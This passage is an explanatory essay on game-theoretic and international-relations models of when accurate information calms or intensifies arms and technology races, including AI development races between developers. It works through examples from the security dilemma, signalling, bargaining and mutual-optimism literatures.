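# When accurate information intensifies or dampens arms and technology races

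## What racing rivals can know about each other

An arms race is a build-up of weapons by rivals who respond to each other. For example, one government orders more warships, and its neighbour sees the order and builds more of its own. A technology race is a competition to be first with a new technology, and a side can often move faster by taking fewer safety precautions. In both kinds of race, each side acts on its beliefs about the other. Scholars disagree about what would happen if those beliefs were all correct.

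Some scholars of international relations trace many races to misread intentions. In the spiral model, the best-known version of this view, states that want only security arm because each mistakes the other for an aggressor, so openness should calm them. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argued that inspections can help when each side is ready to hold back if it expects the other to, although even perfect inspections cannot guarantee that the other side will not turn aggressive later. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They modelled teams competing to build the first powerful artificial intelligence (AI) and found that the danger of a disaster rose as the teams knew more about capabilities, including their own.

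These writers disagree partly because they had somewhat different dangers in mind. Jervis worried about war between states that cannot tell what the other wants, while Armstrong and colleagues worried about a team that knows exactly how close its competitors are and cuts corners to beat them.

### Known weapons and new technologies

The main risks for rivals stockpiling a weapon that both already understand are war and a great deal of wasted money. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) contrast this with a race for a powerful technology that nobody has yet built, in which development itself may cause damage without any enemy action. Their example is an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk, caused by a laboratory in the Soviet biological weapons programme.

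They see two further differences. The prize in a technology race may be a sudden jump in power, which rivals cannot easily divide in a bargain. A state also has more control over the danger than over the outbreak of war, because it chooses how carefully to proceed. For instance, it can continue its biological research more slowly and leave most results unpublished.

In his 1958 essay *Arms Races*, Huntington distinguished races in quantity from races in quality and thought the qualitative ones safer. He even suggested that a qualitative race might be a desirable form of competition between the United States and the Soviet Union, at least compared with limited wars. But he was judging races by whether they led to war, so someone concerned with laboratory accidents has no reason to share his preference.

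### Four kinds of information

Four kinds of information matter to rivals in a race. Capability information is knowledge of what a side can do or build, and how fast. Intention information is knowledge of what a side wants and would do if it could, such as whether it would share the benefits of winning or harm a rival given the chance. Conduct information is knowledge of what a side is doing now, such as whether it has slowed down or kept an agreement. Technology information is knowledge of how dangerous the technology is and how much a lead is worth.

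Some of these kinds of knowledge go out of date faster than others. Ice measured this morning is probably much the same at noon, but intentions can change. Jervis pointed out that leaders cannot bind themselves or their successors, because minds change and new people come to power. A single observation can also provide more than one kind of knowledge. An inspector who visits a base to check that it holds no banned weapons is looking for information about conduct, but may also learn how best to attack the base.

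Even a single kind of information, such as facts about the technology, can either encourage or discourage racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models governments choosing between pausing work on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and racing for it at an assumed 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If everyone knows what capability is needed to build superintelligence, the outcome becomes predictable, which might encourage a confident front-runner to race, whereas uncertainty leaves neither side sure of winning. But learning that the risk was 50 percent rather than 15 would probably make racing less attractive.

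### Who knows what

It also matters who has the information. Armstrong and colleagues worked through three cases, and Emery-Xu and colleagues kept the same three.

In the no-information case, a side does not even know its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers were close to this position in 2013, because developers had a clear idea of their staff and money but did not know how hard AI was to build or which approach would lead to it. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this case as a lower bound, since a state usually has some idea of how to build the technology it wants.

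Private information is something one side knows about itself and its rival does not. Public information is something all sides know and know that the others know. Game theorists use a stricter term, common knowledge, when this continues without end: I know, you know that I know, I know that you know that I know, and so on. If a host whispers the same news to each guest in turn, every guest knows it but cannot count on the others knowing, whereas announcing it at the table makes it common knowledge. The difference matters in a race because each side acts on what it expects the other to do, which depends on what it thinks the other knows.

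Several models of technology races assume that capabilities are common knowledge. Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt this, because the Manhattan Project and the Soviet bioweapons programme were both conducted in great secrecy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing itself is likely to promote secrecy and so hamper public debate about the risks.

However, a rival can infer a secret that no one has disclosed. Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, consider a small country that may have weapons of mass destruction, facing a large power that would attack only out of fear of such weapons. If the small country has none, it gains by letting inspectors in to prove it. So if it keeps them out, the large power can conclude that it is armed. Refusing to disclose keeps a secret only if a party with nothing to hide would also have some reason to refuse.

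### Matching a rival and backing down

To predict what rivals will do with their knowledge, theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own. An equilibrium need not be good for any player. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum by W. G. Nicholson, which considered a British railway towards Seistan, on the Persian-Afghan border, and a possible Russian one. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the two lines would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money without improving its position. Britain should therefore build if Russia does. If Russia reasons the same way, both countries building is a Nash equilibrium, even though neither gains from it.

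Nicholson never mentioned the possibility that neither side might build, an omission that, as Jervis remarks, strongly biased the analysis. Whether that outcome would also have been an equilibrium depends on how each side ranks it against being the only builder. If each side would rather save its money as long as the other does, the game is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag together but may each run off after a rabbit. It has two equilibria, one in which everyone hunts the stag and one in which everyone chases rabbits, and a hunter who doesn't trust the others to hunt the stag will chase a rabbit. If each side would rather build regardless of what the other does, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and the only equilibrium is for both sides to build their railways.

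Baliga and Sjöström (2009), in *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, put stag hunts and their opposite into one small model. Each of two players arms or holds back. Let h be what a player gains from arming as such (a negative number if arming is a burden), c the loss it suffers when both arm, and d the loss when it faces an armed rival unarmed. If the rival arms with probability q, then arming instead of holding back brings a player

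h + (d − c)q.

When d is larger than c, this gain rises with q, so I am more inclined to arm if you do. The choices are then strategic complements. When c is larger than d, the gain falls with q, so I am less inclined to arm if you do, and the choices are strategic substitutes. The standard example of substitutes is the game of chicken, in which each side wants to stand firm but would rather back down than collide. Some made-up numbers illustrate both patterns.

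| | Payoff if the rival arms | Payoff if the rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Complements (h = −1, c = 2, d = 6): arm | −3 | −1 |
| Complements: hold back | −6 | 0 |
| Substitutes (h = 1, c = 6, d = 2): arm | −5 | 1 |
| Substitutes: hold back | −2 | 0 |

When actions are strategic complements, a player does best to match its rival, and when they are strategic substitutes, it does best to do the opposite. A player who learns that its rival is certain to arm will therefore arm under complements and back down under substitutes. Baliga and Sjöström argue that uncertainty causes fear, and so conflict, under complements, but can keep the peace under substitutes by restraining greed.

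It is often hard to say which game a real race resembles. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a model of firms developing a technology that carries a shared risk of disaster, gives one condition under which the firms' choices are complements. When that risk is high relative to profits, each firm would prefer to stop if and only if its rivals stop. Information about what its rivals are doing is very useful to such a firm.

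### How knowing more can hurt

A person deciding alone never loses by learning more, provided that the learning is free and the person reasons well. A farmer can always ignore a weather forecast, so having one cannot leave the farmer worse off. In the 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved that adding noise to a signal can never raise a lone decision maker's expected payoff, whatever the decision.

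The proof does not carry over to games because, as Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014) explain in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, all the players react when what one player can see changes. They illustrate this with two firms selling the same product. Suppose that the price equals 12 minus the total number of units the firms make, and that production costs nothing. If the firms choose at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If the second firm instead sees the first firm's output before choosing, the first firm makes 6 units, knowing that the second's best reply is to make only 3. The first firm then earns 18, and the second earns 9, almost half less than before, even though what it learned was true and useful.

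The second firm cannot avoid the loss by ignoring what it sees, because once the first firm has made 6 units, acting as if it hadn't would only reduce the second firm's profit further. The second firm loses because the first knows it will look. If it had spied in secret, the first firm would have made its usual 4 units, the second firm's best choice would have been to make 4 as well, and neither would have lost anything.

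Information can leave both sides worse off. *'I Don't Want to Know!'* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 1997) shows with examples that information in a game may benefit every player, only the one who receives it, only the one who does not, or nobody. Nobody benefits in a card game of Bassan's, retold in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2020). A card is red or black with equal probability. One player guesses the colour aloud, then the other guesses. If they name the same colour, each gets $2. If they differ, whoever is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing.

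When neither player has seen the card, the second does best to contradict the first, and each has an even chance of winning $6, for an average of $3. If both see the card, the first player names its true colour. The second would now earn nothing by contradicting, so both name the true colour and get $2 each, which is $1 less than they would average without seeing the card. Promising to play as if they hadn't seen it would not help, because the second player would have to give up a certain $2 to keep the promise.

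Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel proved that in a broad class of zero-sum games, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, more information cannot hurt the player who gets it. This result does not apply to arms and technology races, which are not zero-sum because war, waste and accidents can leave every side worse off.

In Baliga and Sjöström's model of arms inspections, a small country does not know whether a large power is fearful or greedy. A fearful power is inclined to attack if the country is probably armed, and a greedy one if it is probably unarmed. Suppose the fearful type attacks when the probability of weapons is above 60 percent and the greedy type when it is below 30 percent. If the country invests just enough for a 30 percent chance of getting weapons and tells nobody whether it succeeded, neither type attacks. If a new technology then reveals the truth, the fearful type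 attacks if the country has weapons, and the greedy type attacks if it has none. The country may therefore decide to build a larger weapons programme than before to deter a greedy power. Baliga and Sjöström had in mind Saddam Hussein, who did not reveal the truth either when he had such weapons or when he had none. Their result depends on real doubt about the large power's motives. If everyone knew the power was only fearful, proof that the country was unarmed would calm it.

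### Spending, safety, disaster and war

Whether information has calmed a race depends on what one measures. The oldest measure is whether war breaks out. Economists and arms control scholars often look at spending, meaning the money and other resources spent on the competition. Models of technology races focus on safety effort, which is how much speed a side gives up to make the technology safe, and on disaster risk, which is the probability that the race ends in an accident that harms every side.

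Safety effort, disaster risk, spending and the chance of war do not always move together. If only the winner uses the technology, as in the basic model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, more safety effort by the loser does not reduce the risk of disaster. Lower spending does not guarantee peace either. Suppose two states learn that one of them is far ahead in the race for a decisive new weapon. The laggard may give up, which lowers spending and lets the leader take more care, so disaster risk falls too. But the laggard has also learned that it will soon face a much stronger rival, and it may attack before that happens. If the two had learned instead that they were level, neither would have had that particular reason to attack, but both would have had a reason to skimp on safety.

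## Models of uncertain motives and the security dilemma

The security dilemma is that much of what one state does to be safer makes others less safe. States can seldom protect themselves as harmlessly as a householder who puts bars on the windows to keep out burglars. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy strong enough for that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies. Jervis built the spiral model on this dilemma.

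The dilemma is worse when leaders do not understand it. A government that thinks its own peacefulness is obvious will conclude that a neighbour who buys weapons in response to its own has nothing to fear and so must be planning an attack. In 1949 the US Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, told the Senate that any nation claiming the NATO treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical proverb that the guilty flee when nobody is chasing them. By that reasoning, a Soviet government that was only afraid of NATO would have looked guilty.

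Leaders can also be too charitable about a rival's motives. Jervis thought the British were predisposed to see Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of their views about how the First World War began. Their policy would have suited a Germany that wanted only security.

### Attack and defence

How much harm a misjudgement does depends on weapons and geography. In Jervis's terms, the offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy another state's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. The balance between offence and defence affects arms spending as well as war. Suppose that fifty cents of defence offsets a dollar of offence. If my neighbour spends an extra $100 million, I can feel as safe as before by spending $50 million. If that worries my neighbour, it can respond with $25 million, and so on, until the race ends with about $200 million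 spent between us. If it takes two dollars of defence to offset a dollar of offence, each response is twice as large as the last. An advantage for the offence may also tempt states to strike first in a crisis.

It also matters whether states can tell defensive arms from offensive ones. Forts and fixed guns cannot be used to invade, so other states can recognise that a peaceful state relying on them is peaceful, and an aggressor gives some warning when it starts to buy other weapons. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga thought the distinction hopeless, because whether a weapon looks offensive or defensive depends on which end of it you are looking at. Jervis agreed that many cases are unclear. Anti-aircraft missiles look defensive, for example, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. He still thought the distinction was often clear enough to be useful, and combined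 it with the offence-defence balance to describe four possible worlds.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive arms look alike | Peaceful states behave like aggressors, and crises easily become wars | The dilemma remains, but peaceful states can often all be fairly safe |
| Offensive and defensive arms look different | Peaceful states can show what they are, but aggression may succeed | Peaceful states can be safe without threatening anyone |

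Leaders act on what they believe about the balance between attack and defence, and they may be wrong. Before 1914 most of them expected attack to bring a quick victory, although trenches and machine guns had given the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argued that if they had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory, though he allowed that war might have broken out anyway. By contrast, he thought accurate information would have made the 1950s more dangerous. Both superpowers relied on nuclear forces that were vulnerable to surprise attack, and leaders who were aware of this would have felt more pressure to strike first. Nobody can test either claim directly, but both rest on the reasoning that accurate information alarms leaders if it shows that attack has the advantage and calms them if it doesn't.

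### How much fear peace can survive

A simple example shows how information about a rival's intentions can matter. Suppose a peaceful state gets 4 if both sides hold back, 3 if it alone arms, 2 if both arm and 0 if it alone holds back. An aggressor always arms. The state believes its rival is an aggressor with probability p, and expects a peaceful rival to hold back. On average, the state gets 4(1 − p) by holding back and 3(1 − p) + 2p, or 3 − p, by arming. Holding back is therefore worthwhile only if p is at most 1/3.

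Suppose two peaceful states each put p at 0.4. Holding back has an expected payoff of 2.4 and arming 2.6, so both arm and each gets 2. If each learns that the other is peaceful, both can hold back and get 4. But if p is 0.2, holding back has an expected payoff of 3.2 and arming 2.8, so a peaceful state holds back. If its rival is an aggressor, it gets 0, but it would have armed and gotten 2 if it had known.

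| | Rival is really peaceful | Rival is really an aggressor |
|---|---|---|
| Fear is high (p = 0.4) | Both arm; the truth lets both stop | Both arm, with or without the truth |
| Fear is low (p = 0.2) | Both hold back, with or without the truth | Only the aggressor arms; the truth makes the peaceful state arm too |

Accurate information about motives therefore calms a race only when states had exaggerated fears of each other. If a peaceful state had wrongly trusted a rival, learning the truth leads it to arm as well, although it is better off knowing.

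Both sides have to know. If I learn that you are peaceful but you still think there is a 40 percent chance that I am not, you will arm, and I will have to arm as well. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, a survey of models of conflict, put this requirement in general form. They set the payoff from mutual restraint at 1 and from mutual arming at 0. A state that arms alone gets g, and one that holds back alone gets −l. Peace is possible only if each side's fear of the other is no greater than

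(1 − g) / (1 − g + l).

On this scale, the example has g = 0.5 and l = 1, which again gives 1/3. Even below this limit, two peaceful states may both arm just because each expects the other to, as in any stag hunt.

The formula also quantifies Jervis's point about defence. Suppose that better fortifications raise the payoff of a state that holds back alone from 0 to 1. The limit then rises from 1/3 to 1/2, so two peaceful states that each see a 40 percent chance that the other is not peaceful can both hold back. Misplaced trust would now do them less harm, so they can hold back without learning anything new about each other's motives.

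### Why a build-up is frightening

It is not obvious why a rational state should become more afraid when its rival arms. If peaceful and aggressive states would buy the same weapons, the purchase is no evidence of which kind the rival is, and the state's fear should not change. Glaser (1997) noted in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* that Jervis had not really explained why fear should increase, and credited Andrew Kydd with a formal treatment of the problem.

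Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, models two states that are each unsure whether the other is greedy or a security seeker, which wants only to be safe. Each is also unsure what the other believes about it. Both privately gather intelligence that is right more often than not. Some security seekers therefore trust their rival and others fear it, and the rival cannot tell which kind it faces.

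Suppose that of every 100 states I might face, 20 are greedy and always build, 20 are frightened security seekers that build to protect themselves, and 60 are trusting and do not build. If I see a build-up, I can rule out the 60 trusting states. Half of the remaining states are greedy, so the probability that my rival is greedy rises from 20 percent to 50 percent, well past the limit of 1/3 in the example above. I have made no error and have no bias, but I am now likely to arm, and if my rival built only out of fear, that would frighten it more.

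How much a rival's build-up raises my fear depends on what I think the rival believes. If I knew that all 80 security seekers were frightened, I would expect all 100 states to build, and a build-up would leave my estimate of the chance that my rival is greedy at 20 percent. If I were sure that no security seeker was frightened, I would expect only greedy states to build, and a build-up would prove greed. That was Acheson's reasoning. A state that is arming out of fear would therefore like its rival to know how afraid it is, but a greedy state would also like to appear frightened.

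Restraint is more convincing because a greedy state can lose more by it than a peaceful one. Kydd found that weak states, and states that would lose a lot from racing and war, are especially likely to hold back to show that they mean no harm. The concession has to carry enough military risk that a greedy state will not simply copy it, but not so much that a peaceful state would be left defenceless and so would not dare to make it.

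### A small chance of a hawk

In Kydd's model a state is either greedy or not, so if greedy states are rare enough, security seekers have no reason to arm. But *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) found that if willingness to arm varies by degrees, even a tiny chance of meeting a real hawk can make an arms race certain.

The simpler model that Baliga and Sjöström published later shows how, here with made-up numbers. Suppose that a leader gains 1 by arming against an unarmed rival and loses 12 by facing an armed rival unarmed. Arming also has a cost that only the leader knows, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. The 10 percent of leaders whose cost is below 1 are hawks, who arm whatever the rival does. A 10 percent chance of facing a hawk makes arming worthwhile for any leader whose cost is below 2.1, so at least 21 percent arm. The same reasoning then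 raises the share to 33 percent, then to 46, 61, 77, 95 and finally 100. Yet in 81 percent of pairs neither leader is a hawk, and each would hold back if sure that the other would. Those pairs could escape the race if both leaders learned that neither is a hawk.

The process can stop before all leaders arm. If the loss from facing an armed rival unarmed is 8 instead of 12, leaders whose private cost of arming is above 8 never arm, and fear leads no more leaders to arm once a third are doing so.

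Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which cheap talk (messages with no direct effect on payoffs) influences whether leaders arm, even though every leader would like the rival to stay unarmed and so has a reason to sound friendly. The equilibrium relies on fairly tough leaders, who care most about matching their rival. They send an aggressive message because it settles what both leaders will do next: if both send one, both hold back, and if only one does, both arm. Very tough leaders and peaceable leaders send friendly messages. After two friendly messages, peaceable leaders hold back, while very tough ones arm and take advantage of them.

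The talk helps because two leaders who have exchanged friendly messages know that neither is fairly tough. Fear can no longer spread from the hawks through the fairly tough to the peaceable. If hawks are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to almost zero. The peaceable leader still risks being deceived. In 1935 Britain agreed to a treaty that limited the German fleet to 35 percent of the size of Britain's, and Baliga and Sjöström describe Hitler's part in it as an insincere dovish strategy, since he signed treaties he did not intend to respect.

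Talk by a third party can make two countries more likely to arm, even if both interpret it correctly. Baliga and Sjöström imagine an extremist who wants the leader of country A to arm and knows how willing the leader is to do so. The extremist stages a provocation only if the leader is wavering, since a determined hawk would arm anyway and a determined dove would not arm even if provoked. Country B can therefore infer from a provocation that A is about to arm, and usually arms too. If the extremist stays quiet, B can infer that A's leader is not wavering and so may be a determined hawk, which also makes B more fearful. In the model, both countries are worse off than they would be without the extremist.

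### When doubt restrains

Doubt leads to fear in these models because arming decisions are strategic complements. In the earlier example, by contrast, they are strategic substitutes, and arming instead of holding back changes a player's payoff by 1 − 4q, where q is the probability that the rival arms. A player who thinks that q is 0.3 holds back, but arms if it learns that the rival is certain to hold back.

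In Baliga and Sjöström's model of arms inspections, the truth can provoke an attack because the small country does not know whether the large power is fearful or greedy. If it knew, compulsory inspections would reveal nothing new. For instance, a small country facing a power known to be greedy would display any weapons it had, so if it displayed none, the large power could infer that it had none.

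In the model, however, a country can prove what weapons it has whenever it likes. Real countries often cannot, and inspections may then help both a frightened power and an unarmed neighbour that has no other way to prove it is unarmed.

### Misread actions

Besides being unsure of each other's motives, the sides may misread each other's actions. Acemoglu and Wolitzky use "mistrust" for uncertainty about a rival's preferences or capabilities, "misperception" for imperfect observation of its actions, and "misunderstanding" for uncertainty about what the rival has seen or how much it trusts one's own side. They study a game with many rounds in which two sides take turns moving first. A side sometimes mistakes a peaceful act for a hostile one, but never the reverse.

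Suppose first that both sides can see how each act came across. If I make a peaceful move and know that you took it for an attack, I can excuse your angry reply and keep trying until you see a peaceful move correctly. Two peaceful sides that begin with enough trust to try eventually settle into peace.

But if I do not know that you misread me, your reply looks like unprovoked hostility, so I retaliate, which confirms your suspicion. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that under some conditions a single misreading in the first round can leave two peaceful sides in conflict permanently. Neither side knows how its own conduct looked to the other, and a more accurate account of the other's latest act would not reveal this.

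If each generation remembers only the rival's latest move, conflict comes and goes. At first, a hostile-looking act is strong evidence of a hostile rival. After many rounds of conflict, any of many past accidents could have started it, so the conflict is weak evidence of what the rival wants, and one side risks cooperating again. The main example is Colombia's Liberals and Conservatives, who fought repeated civil wars from the 1850s to the 1950s.

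When the sides have limited memory, making misreadings rarer can barely reduce conflict, because each one does more damage when a hostile-looking act is harder to attribute to accident. Kydd had predicted roughly that conflict would fall as misreadings became rarer, but from a model in which the sides meet only once. With the payoffs from the earlier example and an initial fear of 20 percent, the sides make a fresh start every 4 rounds if one peaceful act in ten looks hostile, and every 30 rounds if one in a hundred does. Two peaceful sides open with hostility in about 14 percent of rounds in the first case and about 13 percent in the second.

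### When the conflict is real

Supporters of deterrence object that many rivals want things they cannot both have, rather than being peaceful states that fear each other, and that a state that keeps offering reassurance may only look weak. Kydd (2000) also modelled this view, in *Arms races and arms control*. In his model, races arise when two states have a conflict of interest and at least one state's ability to bear more military spending is uncertain. He argued that such a race does not necessarily make war more likely, and may make it less likely by reducing uncertainty about which side is stronger.

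Proof of good intentions would do little to stop a race of this kind, because the states have a real dispute. Reliable information about each side's finances might do more, because if both knew from the start which could keep spending longer, they would have less reason to race to find out. Deterrence theorists can therefore also hold that ignorance causes races, though ignorance of capabilities rather than intentions.

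Randall Schweller, a critic of the spiral model, argued that there is no security dilemma where there is a greedy state. Glaser disagreed because greedy states can also want security. A build-up might deter such a state from acting on its ambitions but also make it more afraid. Glaser also rejected the advice to assume the worst whenever motives are unclear, since this can lead to needlessly provocative policies. However, he noted that a state seeking only security may see a use for expansion that it would not otherwise have seen if it faces a greedy rival, so learning that a rival is greedy can change what a peaceful state wants.

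*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) places Glaser among the optimists, who think that peaceful states can often show they are peaceful by cutting their forces, passing up an easy chance to expand, or buying mainly defensive arms. Offensive realists, who think that great powers can never be confident of each other's intentions, reply that such signals are nearly always either too easy for a hostile state to imitate to be believed or too dangerous to send.

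Kydd answered them with a later model in which two states meet twice. In Yoder and Haynes's version, a peaceful state gets 2 from mutual cooperation, 1 from exploiting a cooperative rival, 0 if neither cooperates and −1 if it is exploited. A hostile state's payoffs are the same except that it gets 2 from exploiting its rival and 1 from mutual cooperation. The payoffs in the first meeting are a fraction of those in the second. Suppose each state thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the other is peaceful. If the fraction is below 40 percent, a hostile state will cooperate in the first meeting so that it can exploit its rival in the second. If it is above about 67 percent, a peaceful state will not risk cooperating in the first meeting. Between these values, only peaceful states cooperate in the first meeting, so they can recognise each other.

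With a 10 percent chance that the other is peaceful, the usable range shrinks to between 20 and 25 percent, but it never disappears as long as there is some initial trust. But rivals cannot always choose their stakes. If two states each see a 20 percent chance that the other is peaceful, and their first dispute matters as much as anything likely to follow, cooperation is too risky even for a peaceful state, and both compete.

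## Models of bargaining, mutual optimism and war

Two states that fully understand each other's motives can still disagree about which would win a war. In *The Causes of War* (1973), the historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin with such a disagreement. Political scientists use the term mutual optimism for cases where both sides expect to do well by fighting. Neither side will then accept the terms the other is willing to offer. At least one side must be wrong, so accurate information about their capabilities should make a settlement easier.

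Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that this explanation is incomplete. Because war is costly, both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement it ends in. To explain a war between rational states, one therefore has to identify what prevented such an agreement.

### The bargaining range

Suppose that states A and B are in dispute over something worth 1 in total, such as a territory, and can divide it in any proportion. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and the war costs the two sides c_A and c_B. On average, fighting is worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. A would therefore rather fight than accept a share below p − c_A, and B would rather fight than let A have more than p + c_B. Both sides prefer any share for A between

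p − c_A and p + c_B

to war. This bargaining range is as wide as the two costs combined, so there is always room for a deal if war costs anything at all.

The argument assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling and that the prize is divisible. Some prizes seem indivisible, such as the Spanish throne, which two princes could not easily have shared. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over who should have it. Fearon thought that states could usually solve this problem with money or concessions on other matters. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) added that they could always draw lots with the same odds as the war and avoid the losses from fighting, although the loser might not honour the result.

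The two sides must also agree about p. Suppose that A puts its chance of winning at 0.7, B puts A's chance at 0.4, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting. A then insists on at least 0.6. B thinks its own chance is 0.6, so it insists on at least 0.5. These demands add up to 1.1, but there is only 1 to divide. If both learn that A's chance is 0.55, A will accept any share of at least 0.45 and B will concede up to 0.65, so they can settle.

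A deal becomes impossible only if the two estimates of A's chance of winning differ by more than the combined costs of war, which here are 0.2. The higher these costs are, the more optimistic the two sides can be without ruling out a deal.

Blainey blamed mutual optimism largely on national moods and wishful thinking. Fearon asked how rational leaders could disagree. Two rational people with the same evidence should reach the same probability, so he concluded that each side must have private information, for instance about its troops, its war plans or what its allies will do. But then each side should realise that its estimate is incomplete, and both could gain by sharing what they know.

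### Why rivals do not simply tell each other the truth

States want to avoid war, but they also want a good bargain, which gives them a reason to lie. Suppose only B knows whether it is strong, with a 0.7 chance of winning, or weak, with a 0.4 chance. Each side again loses 0.1 by fighting, so a strong B will accept nothing below 0.6, while a weak B will settle for 0.3. A makes one offer, and if B refuses it, they fight.

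| A's payoff | B is weak | B is strong |
|---|---|---|
| A offers B 0.3 | 0.7 (B accepts) | 0.2 (war) |
| A offers B 0.6 | 0.4 (B accepts) | 0.4 (B accepts) |

A can guarantee peace by offering 0.6, but a weak B would accept less. If A thinks B is equally likely to be strong or weak, the low offer brings A 0.45 on average and the high offer only 0.4, so A makes the low offer and risks war. The low offer is better for A whenever A puts the probability that B is strong below 60 percent. If A knew B's strength, it would offer just enough for B to accept, and there would be no war.

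B cannot convince A that it is strong by saying so, because a weak B would say the same to try to get 0.6. A similar problem arises if A knows how strong B is but not how much B minds the costs of war. States can therefore agree completely about their relative power and still fight, which Blainey thought very unlikely.

In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but the German foreign secretary had already predicted some blustering from St Petersburg, and it had little effect. Germany hid how firmly it supported Austria because it did not want to look like the aggressor. Fearon suggests that, partly as a result, the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning to Germany until late in the crisis.

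A state can make its threats more believable by doing something a bluffer would be afraid to do, such as mobilising its army. Mobilisation is convincing because it makes war more likely, so trying to inform a rival this way can itself cause a war.

States also have reasons to hide their strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and knew more than the Russians did about its own recently reformed army. Most historians who have studied the case think Japan would have accepted a compromise. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, it would have lost much of the advantage of attacking first.

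Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, argued that states create some of this uncertainty themselves by arming in secret to get a better bargain. To see how, suppose that in the last example B starts out weak but can make itself strong for 0.05 without A noticing. If A were sure that B had not armed, it would offer 0.3, and B would do better to arm and fight. If A were sure that B had armed, it would offer 0.6, and B would do better not to arm, since it would get the 0.6 anyway. Neither belief can last, so in equilibrium B arms 60 percent of the time, A makes the low offer one time in six, and they go to war 10 percent of the time.

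Now suppose that A can see B's weapons. B always arms, because 0.6 minus the cost of the weapons is better than 0.3, and A always offers 0.6. Transparency eliminates war but increases arms spending by two thirds. On average, each side is exactly as well off as before.

### Would optimists learn from each other?

Fey and Ramsay (2007) argued in *Mutual Optimism and War* that rational states could not go to war out of mutual optimism. They begin with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and look only at their own. If both agree to play, the player with the higher number wins a point, the other loses one, and each pays a small fee. If either declines, nothing happens.

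Judging by her own roll alone, Alice should play if she has a 4, 5 or 6. Bob will reason the same way, so he will agree to play only if he has at least a 4. Alice can then only tie or lose with a 4, so she should decline. Bob should decline with a 4 too, so a 5 can also only tie or lose. If they play only with sixes, they always tie and lose the fee, so they never play, whatever they roll.

Fey and Ramsay then proved a general version. In their model, war happens only if both sides stand firm, and either can choose a settlement instead, on terms that do not depend on how it behaved in the crisis. The two sides start with the same beliefs before receiving their private information, and both know when war is about to happen. For them to fight, each side must expect to do better by fighting than by settling. But averaged over all the situations in which they would fight, their chances of winning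 add up to 1, and so do their shares in the settlement. The two sides therefore cannot both expect to gain from fighting, even if war did no damage. Fey and Ramsay found that this still holds if leaders ignore bad news.

If Fey and Ramsay's model described real crises, rivals would not need spies to correct their optimism, because each could learn enough from the other's willingness to fight. Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, objected that the model lets one side impose peace on a rival that would rather fight. Suppose that war would be worth 1/4 to each side and the settlement gives one of them only 1/5. That side would prefer war, but in the model the other can choose to negotiate and the dissatisfied side has to accept its 1/5, whereas in a real crisis it could attack.

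Slantchev and Tarar also thought that a crisis differs from a bet because of bluffing. Alice has no reason to offer to play with a bad roll, so her offer is good evidence that she has rolled well. But a weak state may win concessions from its rival by looking ready to fight, so its apparent willingness is poor evidence of strength. They preferred a model like the one in the table above, in which A is optimistic if it thinks B is probably weak, and B is optimistic if it is strong. In that model, war breaks out if and only if both are optimistic.

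Fey and Ramsay had already objected that war happens in models of this kind only because the rules do not let A make another offer. Once B has refused the low offer, A knows that B is strong, and A would rather make a better offer than fight. Slantchev and Tarar replied that if B could have three or more levels of strength, A might still be optimistic after a refusal. They also found that if A could always answer a refusal with another offer before B could attack, A would never concede anything, because it could go on making offers forever and keep what it had.

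In a further paper, *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) let either side start a war alone. They objected that only one side has private information in Slantchev and Tarar's model, so the optimism there can hardly be mutual, and offered an example in which both sides have private information. Each of two countries is equally likely to have poison gas, gas masks or neither. Peace gives each country half of the prize, and war has a small cost. A country's chances of winning are as follows.

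| | Rival has gas | Rival has masks | Rival has neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country has gas | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Country has masks | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Country has neither | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

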